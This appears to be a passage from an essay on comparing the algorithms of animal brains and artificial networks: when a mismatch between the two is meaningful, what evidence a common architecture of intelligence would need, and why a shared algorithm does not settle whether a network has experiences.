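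A mismatch between two systems is a clear exception only if the measurements are sound and both systems do the same task about equally well, which owls and guinea pigs may not. A mismatch can also disappear when we describe the systems more broadly, as when we treat two methods of modular addition as one procedure. If it persists, the next step is to change one constraint at a time in the artificial network to find out which is responsible.

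To argue that intelligence has a common architecture, we would need to find matching algorithms on many tasks, in systems with different origins, and evidence that these systems also coordinate perception, memory and choice in similar ways. A match on one task would not be enough, because a network that adds up turns as a fly does may be unable to do anything else. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that perform many tasks well, because a specialised system may do better with a shortcut.

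A shared algorithm would also not show that a network has experiences. Some philosophers think that running the right algorithm is enough for experience, but few would say that adding up turns is such an algorithm. Others, including John Searle, think that experience depends on the biology of the brain, so a network could carry out every step and feel nothing. Both sides can accept that the algorithms match, so the match gives neither side a reason to change its view.
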